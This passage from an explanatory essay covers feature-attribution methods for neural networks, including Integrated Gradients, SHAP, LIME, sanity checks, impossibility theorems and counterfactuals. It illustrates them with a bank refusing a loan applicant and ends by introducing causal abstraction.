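Integrated Gradients satisfies completeness, which means the shares add up to the difference between the applicant's score and the baseline's, f(x) − f(x′). If the applicant scores 0.9 and the baseline scores 0.2, the shares must total 0.7. The method also satisfies linearity. If a bank combines two networks by adding 70 per cent of the first network's score to 30 per cent of the second's, the shares combine in the same proportions. Debts with a share of 0.4 in the first network and 0.2 in the second would get 0.34 in the combination. This property applies to how attributions combine, and the networks themselves can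 be nonlinear.

Integrated gradients follows a straight line from the baseline to the application, but other routes also give shares that add up correctly. Sundararajan and colleagues defend the straight line as the only single route that always gives equal shares to interchangeable inputs. In *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023), Lundstrom and Razaviyayn report that other researchers have since found counterexamples to the original claims that the method is unique. They offer four sets of rules that do single it out within a class of methods. Such proofs show that the method follows from the rules, but not that the rules capture what an applicant wants to know.

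### Shapley values

In 1953 Lloyd Shapley worked out a way to divide the winnings of a cooperative game among its players. Lundberg and Lee (2017) built on this idea in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*. Their method, SHAP, treats the entries on a form as the players and the model's score as the winnings.

The calculation starts from the average score, as if the bank knew nothing about the applicant. It then reveals her entries one at a time and records how much each one changes the expected score. Suppose the average is 0.3 and her score is 0.9. If her debts come first and raise the expected score to 0.7, they account for 0.4 and her job history for the remaining 0.2. If her job history comes first and raises it only to 0.4, it accounts for 0.1 and her debts for 0.5. The Shapley value of an entry is its average contribution over every possible order, so her debts get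 0.45 and her job history gets 0.15. These add up to 0.6, the difference between the average and her score.

For a form with M entries, the formula is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] × [ v(S and i) − v(S) ]

S is a group of entries that doesn't include entry i, and |S| is the number of entries in it. v(S) is the expected score when the bank knows only the entries in S, so the last bracket is the change in that score when the bank also learns entry i. The first bracket is the fraction of all orders in which exactly the entries in S come before i. The exclamation mark means multiplying a number by every positive whole number below it, so 3! is 6. The sum covers every possible S.

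Lundberg and Lee proved that, once someone has decided what a missing entry means, only this formula satisfies three conditions. The shares must account for the whole score, and a missing entry must get a share of zero. Finally, if the network changes so that debts make at least as much difference as before in every combination of entries, their share must not fall.

It isn't obvious how the bank should fill in hidden entries. It could use values from random past applicants, but this may create people who can't exist, such as a 22-year-old with 30 years of credit. Or it could use only past applicants who match her on the entries already revealed, but then an entry the network ignores can get credit. Suppose a network refuses only applicants with high debts, half of all applicants have high debts, and exactly those applicants have short job histories. For one of them, revealing either fact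 alone raises the expected refusal score from 0.5 to 1, so each fact gets a share of 0.25, although the network never uses job history. Sarpong and Commey describe a continuing disagreement over which choice is better, and want anyone who reports Shapley values to state which one they made.

The exact calculation also takes a lot of computation. A form with 24 entries has 16,777,216 combinations of known and hidden entries, so most programs estimate the values from a sample of them.

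Even with the same baseline, Shapley values and Integrated Gradients can disagree. Sundararajan and colleagues consider a score equal to the lower of two numbers, each with a baseline of 0. Suppose a lender scores applicants this way on income and savings, and one applicant is rated 1 for income and 3 for savings. Integrated Gradients gives income all the credit, because income is the lower rating all along the line from the baseline to the applicant's ratings. Shapley values give each rating half, because neither raises the score while the other is 0. Sundararajan and colleagues say that preferring one result over the other is "somewhat subjective".

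### LIME

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME, which doesn't use gradients and needs no access to the network's internals. It makes many altered copies of an input, each with some parts switched off. With text it deletes words, and with a photograph it greys out patches. A bank could replace entries on a form with typical values. LIME runs the network on every copy and then looks for a simple weighted sum that gives similar scores, paying most attention to the copies that resemble the original. It chooses the sum g with the lowest total of

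Σ π(z) × (f(z) − g(z))² + Ω(g)

Here z is an altered copy of the input, f(z) is the network's score for it, and g(z) is the sum's approximation of that score. The weight π(z) shrinks as the copy differs more from the original, and Ω(g) penalizes complexity, usually by limiting how many inputs the explanation can use. The attributions are the weights in the fitted sum.

Rudin criticises this kind of imitation, although LIME's only has to match the network near one applicant. Ribeiro and his co-authors accept that even there, the network may behave too irregularly for any weighted sum to describe it faithfully. They suggest measuring how well the sum fits and telling the user the result.

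Lundberg and Lee showed that LIME's procedure produces Shapley values if the copies are weighted in one particular way and there is no penalty for complexity. LIME's own weights were a matter of judgement, and the attributions they produce may not account for the whole score.

### Two lenders and one applicant

Suppose a loan applicant has high debts (x₁ = 1) and a short job history (x₂ = 1), where 0 would mean she didn't have the problem. Two lenders refuse her. The lenient one refuses only people with both problems, so its refusal score is f = x₁x₂. The strict one refuses anyone with either problem, so its score is f = x₁ + x₂ − x₁x₂. Both scores are 1 for her and 0 for someone with neither problem.

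The table lists the values each method gives for debts and job history, in that order. Sarpong and Commey use the product x₁x₂ to show how a baseline affects an attribution. The lending story, the strict lender and the other figures are simple calculations, not results from their survey.

| | Lenient lender | Strict lender |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients, baseline (0, 0) | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5 |
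| Shapley values, baseline (0, 0) | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5 |
| Plain gradient at (1, 1) | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| LIME, with the weights described below | 0.67, 0.67 | 0.33, 0.33 |
| Integrated Gradients or Shapley values, baseline (1, 0) | 0, 1 | 0, 0 |

The Shapley calculation starts with an applicant who has neither problem and adds the problems one at a time, in both orders. The lenient lender refuses only when the second problem is added, while the strict lender refuses as soon as the first is. Each problem comes first in one order and second in the other, so it gets half the credit for the refusal at both lenders.

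Integrated Gradients produces the same figures with a different calculation. It averages each input's gradient along the line from (0, 0) to (1, 1), where both entries equal α. The gradient for debts is α at the lenient lender, rising from 0 to 1, and 1 − α at the strict lender, falling from 1 to 0. Both gradients average 0.5, as do those for job history.

So the lenders could send her identical attributions, even though the lenient lender would approve her loan if she solved either problem and the strict lender only if she solved both. To learn what she could change to get a loan, she would need what Wang and colleagues call a counterfactual explanation, which identifies a small change in the input that would alter the result.

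The plain gradient does distinguish the lenders. Slightly reducing either problem would lower her score at the lenient lender, but would not change it at the strict lender while the other problem remained. But the strict lender would tell her that neither her debts nor her job history had counted if it treated its gradients as shares of the decision.

Suppose the bank uses LIME, tries all four combinations of the two problems, and halves a copy's weight for each problem it removes. The original application then has a weight of 4, each copy with one problem has 2, and the copy with none has 1. The best-fitting sums give each problem 0.67 at the lenient lender and 0.33 at the strict one. With equal weights, each problem would again get 0.5 at both lenders. An applicant who saw only one pair of numbers would struggle to work out the lender's rule.

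The last row compares her with someone who has high debts and a long job history. The lenient lender would have approved that person, so her short job history gets all the credit. The strict lender would have refused them too, so there is no difference to explain and both entries are 0. All the figures in the table are correct, but they are answers to different questions.

### Why a better formula would not help

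Any method that satisfies completeness and treats interchangeable entries equally would give these same shares. At both lenders, the two problems are interchangeable and the applicant's score differs from the baseline's by 1, so each problem must get 0.5.

Taimeskhanov and Garreau (2025), in *Feature Attribution from First Principles*, think the usual rules are too restrictive, so they give up completeness but keep linearity. In one version of their method, the attribution for debts is the average score of everyone with the same debts as the applicant, assuming their job histories are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The attributions are again 0.5 and 0.5 for the lenient lender, but 1 and 1 for the strict lender. The method distinguishes the lenders, but the strict lender's attributions add up to 2, so they are no longer shares of one decision.

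Another of the usual rules, which Sundararajan and colleagues require, is that two networks that always give the same scores must get the same attributions, however differently they work inside. This makes sense for dividing credit, because rearranging a network's units shouldn't change an applicant's explanation. But it means the attributions can't show how the network reached its score. If one network added numbers by the school method and another used the two parallel estimates found in Claude 3.5 Haiku, and both always gave the same answers, their attributions would be identical.

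The numbers also don't show why an entry affected the decision. A short job history might count against the applicant because the network has learned that people in new jobs are more likely to lose them, or because it uses job history as a rough guide to age. The share could be 0.5 in both cases. A bank could defend the first pattern much more easily, but it would have to investigate further to find out which one its network used. Sundararajan and colleagues acknowledge this limit, writing that they have not addressed interactions between inputs "or the logic employed by the network".

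### What a heat map doesn't show

Researchers usually display attributions for a photograph as a heat map, in which the brightest pixels are the ones that counted most. Simonyan and colleagues made theirs from the size of each pixel's gradient, taking the largest of the three values for red, green and blue. They say the map shows where in the picture the evidence for an object lies.

Knowing where the evidence lies doesn't reveal which feature the network detected there. The model in Zerilli's example, which used snow to tell wolves from huskies, comes from the paper that introduced LIME. Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained it on 20 photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. On 60 more photographs, it predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom. LIME can highlight the background patches, but it would highlight the same ones whether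 the model was responding to snow, brightness or a lack of grass. To find out which, someone would have to test the model on a husky on white sand or a pale carpet.

Sundararajan and colleagues had a similar result with a network that grades eye damage caused by diabetes. Their map highlighted what seemed to be lesions in a photograph of the retina, with positive values around the edges and negative values inside. They concluded that the network was focusing on the boundary of the lesion. That is a reasonable guess, but the map alone can't show whether the network recognised a lesion or responded to any sharp change in colour.

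LIME explains an image label by switching patches of the picture on and off, which doesn't work when the evidence is spread across the whole picture. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a model that labels photographs "retro" because of their sepia colour.

### What attribution does well

Defenders of attribution can reply that it was only meant to show which inputs a result depended on, compared with some alternative. That is often enough to reveal a mistake, especially when an input shouldn't have counted.

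Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a program that sorted messages from online discussion groups into those about Christianity and those about atheism. It classified 94 per cent of test messages correctly, but LIME showed that one of its predictions rested on words such as "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22 per cent of the training messages, and 99 per cent of those were in the atheism group. On a new collection of web pages, the program's accuracy was only 57.3 per cent.

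They also trained a version without many of the misleading words. It did worse on the test messages, at 88.6 per cent, but better on the web pages, at 69 per cent. People with no expertise in machine learning were good at choosing the better program when they saw explanations of both programs' predictions. Anyone going by the test scores would have chosen the worse one. People could see that "Posting" shouldn't matter without knowing how it combined with other words. Similarly, a bank that found an application number among its most important inputs would know that something had gone wrong.

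The wolf experiment supports the same conclusion. Ribeiro and colleagues showed 27 graduate students ten photographs with the model's answers, two of which were wrong, and then the same photographs with LIME's explanations.

| | Before the explanations | After |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the model | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Mentioned snow as something it might use | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

Some students might have noticed the snow on a second look anyway, but the change is large. The result also shows how much people add to a heat map, because the students had to identify the patches LIME marked as snow themselves.

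Attribution can also help engineers find faults in a network. Sundararajan and colleagues examined a network that predicts whether a molecule will act on a particular target, such as a protein, and found that several atoms had identical attributions despite having different neighbours. This led them to a design fault that had stopped the network from properly combining information about atoms with information about the bonds between them. Without the attributions, they might not have looked for the fault, although the attributions didn't explain it.

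### Giving credit to combinations

Researchers have partly fixed the problem with the two lenders by crediting combinations of inputs as well as single ones. Sarpong and Commey describe two such methods. The Shapley-Taylor index extends Shapley values to groups of inputs, and Integrated Hessians extends Integrated Gradients to pairs by measuring how the effect of one input changes as another changes.

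For two entries and a baseline of (0, 0), the Shapley-Taylor index first gives each entry the effect it has alone, then gives the pair whatever remains:

pair = f(1, 1) − f(1, 0) − f(0, 1) + f(0, 0)

At the lenient lender, neither problem has any effect alone, so each gets 0 and the pair gets 1. At the strict lender, each problem is enough for a refusal, so each gets 1 and the pair gets 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1. The negative value corrects for counting the same refusal twice. Each lender's values still add up to 1, but the explanations now differ, and the applicant could use them to work out whether she has to solve one problem or both.

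The explanations also get much longer. A form with 24 entries has 276 pairs and 2,024 groups of three, and a network may combine more than three entries at once. A bank would have to choose which combinations to tell her about.

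## Tests and theorems on whether attributions can be trusted

A bank's list of inputs and combinations for an applicant, however long, is useless if the method that produced it hardly depends on the bank's network. In 2018, researchers found this fault in some popular methods for explaining how networks classify photographs.

### Explaining a network that has learned nothing

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) made heat maps for a trained network. They then replaced its weights with random numbers, starting at the last layer and working back towards the input, and compared new maps with the originals at each stage. A network with random weights has learned nothing, so a map that reflects what the trained network learned should look very different from one made for the randomised network.

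In a second test they trained a new network on pictures with shuffled labels, so that a picture of a 3 might be labelled 7. The network memorised more than 95 per cent of the shuffled labels but did no better than chance on new pictures. Its maps, too, should have differed from those of a network trained on the real labels.

The plain gradient passed both tests, as did Grad-CAM, which makes a coarse map from the gradients at a late layer. Guided backpropagation failed. It works like the gradient but discards negative values on the way back through the layers, which makes the maps more attractive. Those maps barely changed even when every weight in the network was random. They looked much like the output of an edge detector, a simple program that outlines the shapes in a picture without using a trained network.

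Integrated Gradients was harder to judge because its map looked less changed than it was. After Adebayo and colleagues randomised several blocks of layers, they could still make out the shape of a bird in the map. But the positive and negative values were scrambled, and when they included the signs, the new map had almost no correlation with the original.

A clear outline of a bird in an attribution map shows only that the picture contains a bird if a random network produces the same outline, but it is easy to take it as evidence that the network recognised the bird. Adebayo and colleagues give a medical example. If someone assigned diagnoses to CT scans at random and the map stayed the same, the map can't have explained how the scans relate to the diagnoses.

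### Why the test can't rank methods

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, replied that the pictures might be causing the problem. A good map for a trained network would highlight a handwritten digit, but so might a good map for a random network, because the digit is usually the only thing in the picture to respond to. The two maps could then look alike even if the method was sound.

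They designed tasks in which the right map would differ between networks that had learned the task and networks that had not. In one, a network received two photographs joined together, such as an espresso and a baboon, and had to name the one that belonged to a particular group. Guided backpropagation highlighted only the espresso for the trained network, but both photographs for networks that had not learned the task. It therefore passed the test, as did the plain gradient.

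So guided backpropagation does depend on the weights in some settings. On ordinary photographs, it can still give much the same map for a trained network and one with random weights. But a single failure doesn't show that a method fails everywhere.

Padmanabhan, Plöger and colleagues (2023), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors*, tried four methods on three programs that find objects in photographs, and concluded that the results depended more on the program than on the method. Guided backpropagation did well on one program because it gave the same result as the plain gradient. The method normally discards values at the step where a network's units turn negative totals into zero, and that program's network doesn't have this step.

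*Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (Binder, Weber and colleagues, 2022) identifies a more basic problem with using the weight test to compare methods. A method that produced only random specks would get an excellent score, because two sets of random specks have nothing in common. Gradients in deep networks are noisy, which may partly explain why they score so well.

They also showed that a faithful map should sometimes change little when a network's weights are randomised. If the early layers filter out the surface of a lake, the later layers can't respond to it, whatever their weights. When the researchers randomised one layer of a network with connections that skip layers, the network's scores changed little, so its map should have changed little too.

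In a different test, the researchers blurred the patches each method had marked as most important and measured how the network's output changed. Guided backpropagation did better than the gradient and Integrated Gradients. Several of the researchers had helped invent another method that did badly on the weight test and well on this one, so they had a stake in the outcome, but their argument about random specks holds regardless.

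Binder and colleagues conclude that the weight test can show whether a method responds to the weights at all, but not which of two passing methods is better. This is roughly the current view. Sarpong and Commey call such checks necessary but not sufficient, since a method can pass them and still be uninformative for the task. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) uses the weight test only as a complement to other evidence.

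*FedXCrop* (2026), a paper on detecting crop diseases, uses the test in this limited way. One of its methods was SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over several noisy copies of a picture. After the researchers randomised the network's final classifier, the new SmoothGrad maps still had a correlation of 0.75 with the originals, compared with 0.39 for Grad-CAM. SmoothGrad had seemed better at locating diseased spots on leaves, but the researchers warn that much of its map comes from the picture and not from what the classifier learned.

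The methods a bank is most likely to use have done better. *On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions* (2023) found that methods that remove inputs, such as Shapley values and LIME, reliably pass the weight test. In *GNN-VIEW* (2026), which examines a weather-forecasting network, Integrated Gradients also did fairly well despite its reputation. Because results vary with the network and the task, a bank would still need to run the test on its own model. The test is easy to run, but passing it is a low bar, as *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) says of comparisons with random networks in general.

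### Same attribution, opposite effects

An attribution method can depend on a model's weights and still mislead an applicant who wants to know what would happen if she paid off some of her debts. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022) that any complete and linear method, including Integrated Gradients and SHAP, can mislead in this way.

Suppose two networks use debt as their only input. Both give a refusal score of 0.2 to an applicant with no debts and 0.7 to one who owes £20,000. If the baseline is the applicant with no debts, any attribution method that satisfies completeness must, for both networks, assign the full difference of 0.5 to the second applicant's debts.

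The first network's score rises steadily as debts increase. The second network's score rises to 0.8 at £16,000 and then falls, perhaps because the few past borrowers with larger debts were mostly wealthy. If she pays off £2,000, her score drops to 0.65 at the first network and rises to 0.75 at the second. Her attribution is identical in both cases, so she can't use it to tell whether paying would help. (The figures are invented, but the proof uses the same idea.)

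Bilodeau and colleagues show that for any behaviour near the applicant and any share, there is a network that has both. One can build it by leaving a network unchanged near the applicant and adjusting its scores somewhere between her and the baseline until the share reaches the chosen value. If the score is a sum of separate effects, linearity means that adding other entries to the form doesn't change the share for debts.

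The proof assumes that the baseline includes cases outside the range of changes the applicant is asking about, which is nearly always true. It also assumes that the type of model can represent a function made of a few connected straight lines, as ordinary neural networks can.

### What "no better than guessing" means

The theorem concerns the worst case. Imagine someone who sees only the attribution and has to say whether the score rises or falls as debts increase. Let p be her lowest chance of being right about any network whose score rises, and q her lowest chance for any network whose score falls. Then

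p + q ≤ 1

The two networks in the example have the same attribution, so she must treat them alike. If she says "rises" 70 per cent of the time, she is right about the first network 70 per cent of the time and about the second 30 per cent. These rates add up to 100 per cent, as they would if she tossed a coin and was right about each network 50 per cent of the time.

The theorem shows that attributions can fail this badly, but not that they do so for a particular bank's network. Training may rarely produce the awkward shapes that the proof relies on. To test this, Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of eight datasets, including one on credit approval. They moved one input at a time by up to a tenth of its range, recorded how the output changed, and checked whether someone could have predicted the change from the attributions. For SHAP and Integrated Gradients, the predictions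 were close to guessing in almost all the experiments.

Three simpler methods (the gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME) sometimes did much better on tables of data. Every method was close to guessing on pictures, but those results matter less because the researchers asked about single pixels, and few people want to know what would happen if one pixel changed.

They applied the theorem to three tasks. The first is to tell whether the output responds to small changes in an input. For small enough changes, the gradient always gives the right answer, while complete and linear methods may not, because they also depend on the distant baseline. The second is to find spurious features, such as a watermark on an X-ray that the network should ignore. A share of zero doesn't prove that the network ignores the watermark. The third is recourse, where the applicant needs to know whether to raise or lower an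 entry.

People do read attributions in a way the theorem shows to be unreliable. Bilodeau and colleagues quote a 2021 study of cancer trials which concluded that eligibility rules had no effect on overall survival if their Shapley values were close to zero. A value near zero could also mean that a rule helped in some combinations and did harm in others. But the proof is for inputs that can vary over a range, and a trial either applies a rule or doesn't, so the proof fits this example only loosely.

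The attributions in the example can still correctly divide the difference between the applicant and the baseline, but it is a mistake to present them to her as advice.

### Asking the network again

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding exactly what the question is and then running the model many times to answer it. If the bank wants to know whether its network responds to an entry, it can try random values for that entry and see whether any of them moves the score by more than a chosen amount. A change it sees this way is real. It can miss one, but the chance of catching it after n tries is

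1 − (1 − s)ⁿ

where s is the share of possible values that would reveal the change. If a tenth of them would, 22 tries give a 90 per cent chance of finding one.

This works only if the score can't change too steeply, because any reasonable number of tries could miss a very narrow spike. The number of runs needed also grows exponentially with the number of inputs that vary together. In one example, with ten inputs and a limit on how steeply the score can change, the researchers needed about 20,000 runs for a chance above 90 per cent. That would be easy with a small credit network but expensive with a large language model reading long files.

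Repeated runs also suit the law better, because they produce the kind of explanation that the Court of Justice suggested in CK's case.

A single such result still reveals little about the network as a whole. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, call an explanation informative if it reduces the complexity of the set of models that could have produced the decision. By that standard, neither the gradient nor a counterfactual is informative if the model could be any smooth function, and SHAP isn't informative if the model could be any decision tree. A counterfactual such as "We would have approved you with debts of £8,000" can still be true and useful to the applicant, even if it leaves an engineer with almost as many possible models as before.

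### Two nearly identical entries

Attributions can also change when a bank retrains its network, even if the new network is just as accurate. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, argue that this is unavoidable when inputs are strongly correlated. They prove that no ranking of the inputs can have all three of these properties:

- It is faithful, meaning that it puts one input above another whenever the model's attributions do.
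- It is stable, meaning that it stays the same when someone retrains the model.
- It is complete, meaning that it ranks every pair of inputs. (This is a different property from the completeness of Integrated Gradients.)

The main assumption is that for any two correlated inputs, training can produce one model that relies more on the first and another that relies more on the second. The rankings measure each input's importance across a whole model, not its share in one decision.

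Suppose total debts and monthly repayments rise and fall almost exactly together, so a network can predict default equally well from either. A bank trains its network twice from different random starting weights, and the first version relies mostly on debts while the second relies mostly on repayments. A complete ranking must put one of them first, and a stable ranking must put the same one first for both versions. A ranking that is both complete and stable is therefore wrong about one of the versions.

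Caraker and colleagues checked the proof with Lean, a program that verifies mathematical arguments. Lean can confirm that the conclusion follows from the assumption, but not that real networks satisfy that assumption. The researchers report unstable rankings in 68 per cent of 77 public datasets, which suggests that the assumption often holds in practice.

Some of their other claims are less secure. They compare ranking two correlated inputs to tossing a coin, but this is exact only if the inputs are interchangeable. In their test on artificial data, single models reversed the order of correlated pairs 16 to 19 per cent of the time. They also predict that in boosted decision trees, a common kind of model, one of two inputs with a correlation of 0.9 should look about 5.3 times as important as the other. They measured ratios of 1.3 to 2.5, depending on the size of the trees.

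As a remedy, they propose training many models, say 25, averaging the SHAP values and reporting a tie when two inputs can't be separated. Averaging cut the reversals in the artificial data to between 3 and 4 per cent. The inputs in that test presumably differed a little in importance, because the averages for interchangeable inputs would still come out in a random order. Only reporting a tie makes the ranking stable for inputs that really are interchangeable.

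An average over 25 models is a reasonable summary of what the data support, but it explains a refusal poorly because 24 of those models had nothing to do with it. American and European law are both concerned with what actually went into the decision, so if the network that refused the applicant relied on repayments, the bank should say so. Caraker and colleagues accept that someone investigating a particular model needs that model's attributions, and suggest adding a warning that they are unstable.

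The warning matters if the bank retrains often. An applicant might hear in May that her debts counted most and in June that her repayments did, although nothing about her had changed. The bank could avoid this by giving them as a single reason, "your debts and the repayments on them", which would be true of both versions of the model.

*The Attribution Impossibility* is a preprint by three independent researchers. It wrongly says that Bilodeau and colleagues proved that completeness and linearity can't coexist, when SHAP and Integrated Gradients have both. The error doesn't affect its short proof, which any reader can check, but it is a reason for caution about its longer list of claims.

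### Different methods, different reasons

A bank can get conflicting attributions from the same model by using two methods. Krishna and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, measured how often this happens. One measure is the share of top inputs that two methods have in common. If each method lists five reasons for a refusal and three appear on both lists, the agreement is 0.6. Stricter measures also require the shared inputs to be in the same order or to affect the decision in the same direction.

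"The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning" compared six methods, including LIME, SHAP and Integrated Gradients, on data that included credit records, and found that the methods often disagreed. People who use these methods at work mostly had no principled way to choose between them and relied on rules of thumb.

The methods can disagree without any of them being wrong, since they may measure different things. But a bank that is free to choose could pick whichever method made its decision look best. Slack and colleagues showed in 2020 that people can design a biased model so that LIME and SHAP give attributions that hide the bias. A regulator should therefore want the bank to choose its method before seeing the results, and should be able to run the model herself.

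### Testing attributions against known answers

Such disputes can't be settled by checking which method gives the right answer, because nobody knows the right answer for a real network. *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (2026) points out that the bird in a photograph can't simply be marked as the correct explanation, because the network may also have used the background.

Its solution is a set of artificial pictures of circles, squares and triangles against crowded scenes from the *Where's Waldo?* books. The scenes contain no clue to the answer, so a method that highlights the background has made a mistake. But a network might recognise a triangle from one corner, and a method that correctly highlighted only that corner would get a lower score for missing the rest.

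*XAI-Units* (2025) avoids this problem by building both the models and the data by hand, so the researchers know how each model uses its inputs. A bank could do the same on a small scale. It could write a network that refuses anyone whose debts exceed 40 per cent of income and ignores everything else on the form, then check whether an attribution method attributes any of the network's decisions to job history.

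*A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (2026) criticizes some earlier benchmarks for tabular data because they define the right answer from the data without regard to what the model does, and others because they work only for particular methods or settings. It also notes that several give each input a single importance score for the whole dataset. Such scores don't help to check an explanation of why one particular person was refused.

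Hand-built models are much simpler than trained networks, so a method that does well on them may still fail on the bank's network. Even perfect knowledge of a model doesn't always determine the right share of credit for each input, as the example of the two imaginary lenders showed. Benchmarks are best at catching clear errors, such as giving credit to an input the model never uses.

### When attribution is still useful

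If a model is a simple weighted sum, the usual methods all show how the score responds to each entry. For a deep network, the gradient reliably shows how the score responds to very small changes. A bank could also train its network so that higher debts never lower the refusal score. The applicant would then know that paying off debts couldn't hurt her, and the attribution would only have to show how much her debts had counted compared with a stated baseline.

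Attribution can also reveal that a network uses something it shouldn't, such as an application number. With Integrated Gradients, or with Shapley values that fill in hidden entries independently of the known ones, an entry the network never uses gets a share of exactly zero, so a share clearly different from zero means the network uses that entry somewhere. Bilodeau and colleagues' theorem doesn't rule out this inference, because the inference doesn't depend on how the score changes near the applicant. However, an entry the network does use can also get a share of zero if its effects cancel out. A bank therefore shouldn't offer a low share for postcode as proof that postcode played no part.

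If an application form has two dozen entries, the bank can skip attribution and rerun the model with each entry changed in turn. Attribution is more useful when a language model reads a long file of letters and bank statements, because nobody can try every possible change to thousands of words. An attribution can suggest which passages to remove first, and the bank can then rerun the model without them to see whether the decision changes.

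## What explaining a deep network's decision would require

If a bank deletes a statement from a loan file, reruns its model and gets a different decision, it knows that the statement mattered. It still doesn't know what the network did with the statement, or whether the same information would count against another applicant. Philosophers have long argued about what an explanation must contain, and their answers help show what else the bank would need to know.

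### What an explanation should contain

James Woodward's *Making Things Happen* (2003) ties explanation to intervention, which means changing one thing without disturbing anything else that could affect the outcome by another route. Changing only the debts on the applicant's form is an intervention, but comparing her with past customers who owed less is not, because those customers may also have earned more. Geiger, Harding and Icard take the same approach in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025). They hold that explaining an outcome means identifying what made the difference to it, answering questions about what would have happened if things had been different, and making some control over it possible, at least in principle.

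People also tend to want to know why one thing happened instead of another. Peter Lipton (1990), in *Contrastive Explanation*, argued that a good answer cites a difference between the two cases. If the applicant asks why the bank refused her instead of approving her, "Your debts were too high" may be a good answer. But if she asks why it refused her and approved her neighbour, who owes just as much, her debts don't explain the difference. The bank has to cite something that differs, such as the length of their credit histories. Sarkar (2022), in *Is explainable AI a race against model complexity?*, draws further lessons from Tim Miller's review of research on how people explain things to one another. People pick a few causes from a very large number, and they find causes more helpful than statistics about how likely the outcome was.

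Philosophers of biology have asked for more than causes in an explanation. In *Thinking about Mechanisms*, Machamer, Darden and Craver (2000) hold that explaining how something works means describing its parts, what each part does and how their organisation produces the result. In a network the parts are internal quantities, and describing them has to include what they represent. Geiger, Harding and Icard use three conditions for representation. A group of units represents financial strain if its activity carries information about strain, the network uses that information to reach its score, and the activity can misrepresent strain. The last condition lets an engineer explain a refusal by saying that the network misrepresented the person's financial strain.

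Kathleen Creel (2020), in *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*, distinguishes between knowing the algorithm a system follows, knowing how its code carries out that algorithm, and knowing what happened on a particular run. A bank has its network's code and can record every number in a run, but it lacks an algorithm that anyone can understand.

Any algorithm short enough to understand will probably describe a large network only approximately and only for some inputs. An honest explanation therefore has to include which applicants it covers and how often it fails.

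### What counterfactual explanations provide

In *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box* (2017), Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell proposed giving people the smallest change that would have led to a different decision. To find it, a computer searches for the altered application x′ with the lowest total of

λ(f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

x is the original application, f(x′) is the network's score for the altered application, x′, y′ is the score the applicant needs, and d measures how much the two applications differ. The computer raises λ until the score is close enough to y′.

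The choice of d affects which counterfactual the bank gives. Wachter and colleagues divide the change in each entry by how much that entry usually varies. Suppose debts typically vary by £4,000 between applicants and incomes by £10,000, and an applicant would get the loan if she owed £4,000 less or earned £15,000 more. The distances are 1 and 1.5, so the bank would tell her about the change in debt. She might find it easier to earn more, for instance if she is about to start a better job, so the bank should offer her several counterfactuals.

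| What an explanation should provide | "We would have approved you with debts of £8,000 instead of £12,000" |
|---|---|
| What would have changed the outcome | Yes, for one change |
| Why this outcome and not another | Yes, for refusal instead of approval |
| Which internal quantities carried the decision, and what they stand for | No |
| How far the account extends to other applicants | No |
| How much of the network's behaviour it fails to capture | No |
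| Something its audience can use | Yes, if she can pay off £4,000 |

This is a good result for the applicant. She could also have used counterfactuals to learn which of the two imaginary lenders required her to solve both problems, which she couldn't learn from their identical attributions. An engineer learns much less, because the sentence is equally true of a network that measures financial strain and one that treats debts as a sign of the applicant's age.

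### Matching a network to a simple model

Causal abstraction is a way of testing whether a network follows an algorithm that people can understand. A researcher writes down a simple model of the decision, with a few intermediate steps, and proposes which parts of the network correspond to each step. The model and the network match if changing a part of the network always has the effect that the model predicts. Geiger, Harding and Icard write this as

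τ(Run(Lᵢ)) = Run(H_ω(i))

L is the network, H is the simple model, and i is a change to the network's internals. The function ω translates that change into a change to the model, and τ translates the network's resulting state into a state of the model. The equation requires that running the altered network and then translating its state give the same result as translating the change and then running the altered model.

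One example is a task that psychologists have given to children and chimpanzees. They see two pairs of objects, and the right answer is "yes" if both pairs match or both pairs differ. A simple model of the task records whether each pair matches, then answers "yes" if the two records agree.

Geiger and his co-authors also built a small network for this task by hand. Four numbers describe the objects, and here each is 0 or 1. The first two hidden units calculate x₁ − x₂ and x₂ − x₁, with negative results set to zero, so both are 0 if the first pair matches and one of them is 1 if it doesn't. Two more units do the same for the second pair. If a is the total of the first two units and b is the total of the other two, the later layers calculate

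|a − b| − 0.99(a + b)

and the network answers "yes" unless the result is above zero.

Suppose the first pair of inputs is 1, 0 and the second is 1, 1. The first pair differs and the second matches, so a is 1 and b is 0. The result is 0.01, and the network outputs "no".

An interchange intervention copies part of the network's activity from one run into another. A researcher runs the network on a different input whose first pair is 1, 1, which sets the first two units to 0. She then repeats the original run but overwrites those two units with the copied values. Now a and b are both 0, the result is 0, and the network answers "yes". The simple model predicts this, because changing its first record from "differs" to "matches" makes the two records agree.

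It also predicts when the answer should not change. If she copies the two units from an input whose first pair is 0, 1, they change from 1 and 0 to 0 and 1. The two numbers in that pair still differ, so a is still 1 and the answer should stay "no", which it does.

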